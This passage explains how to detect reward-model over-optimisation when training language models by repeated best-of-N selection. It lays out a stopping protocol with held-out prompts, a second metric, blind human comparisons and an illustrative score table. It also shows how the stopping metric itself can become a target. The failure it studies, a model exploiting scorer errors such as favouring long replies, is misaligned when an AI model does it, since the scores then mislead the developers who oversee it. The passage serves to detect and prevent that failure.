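Stopping training early has no downside if the developers know when to stop. They can't tell from the selection metric when quality has peaked, so they need other measurements.

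### A test protocol

A practical protocol uses one metric to select answers, another to decide when to stop, and human judgements to check both.

1. Before training, the developers set aside two groups of prompts that the loop never trains on. They use one group after every round and save the other for the end.
2. They use the first metric alone to select training answers.
3. After each round, the new model writes one answer to each prompt in the first group, and both metrics score it. Scoring the best of several answers would bring back the winner's curse.
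4. People compare a random sample of these answers with the previous model's, without knowing which is which.
5. The developers keep a copy of every model, so that they can go back if the second metric or the human judgements get worse.

The second metric must make different mistakes from the first. Eisenstein and colleagues used two models as judges, a large reward model trained on the same preference data as the reward models under test and a general language model that had never seen this data. The general model's verdicts showed more over-optimisation. In an earlier experiment, in 2022, Bai and colleagues trained two reward models on separate halves of the preference data, one for training the policy and one for measuring it. The two models' scores diverged as the policy moved away from its starting point, but Eisenstein and colleagues think the experiment may have understated the problem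 because the models shared their pretraining data.

The table shows how the scores might develop over four rounds. Both metrics use the same scale, and the figures are illustrative.

| Round | Total gain, selection metric | Total gain, second metric | Gap | Second metric's rise per point on the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 3.1 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 3.9 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 0.13 |
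| 4 | 4.5 | 1.4 | 3.1 | −0.33 |

A widening gap is a warning, but it doesn't by itself show that the model is getting worse. If half of every gain on the selection metric is luck, the gap widens in every round even as quality rises. A steady value in the last column suggests ordinary noise, while a falling one suggests that selection has begun to exploit errors. Here the developers should become suspicious in the third round and stop no later than the fourth.

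With enough human comparisons, we can tell whether the third model is better than the second. If two models are equally good, the win rate from 100 comparisons has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so a result of 55% means little. With 400 comparisons the standard error is 2.5 points, and the same result is fairly good evidence of a difference. It also helps to track simple features such as average length and the share of replies with lists, which are easy to count and would have revealed the failures that Eisenstein and colleagues found in their ensembles.

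### When the stopping metric becomes a target

The second metric stays reliable only while developers rarely use it to make decisions. If they train 20 versions of a model with different values of N, thresholds and numbers of rounds, and keep the version that scores highest on the second metric, they are doing best-of-20 selection on models instead of answers. If all 20 are equally good and the metric's errors have a standard deviation of one point, the winner will still appear about 1.9 points better than average.

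Testing the chosen model on new prompts removes the part of this error that came from the particular prompts, but not systematic errors. If the second metric favours long replies, for example, repeated choices will favour settings that lengthen replies, and the model will score well on any set of prompts. The gap between the two metrics may even close, because both now reward the same fault.

Developers should use the final group of prompts only once, with human judges who played no part in earlier choices. If they change the settings after a disappointing result, they have used that group for selection too, and they need new prompts to test the next version.
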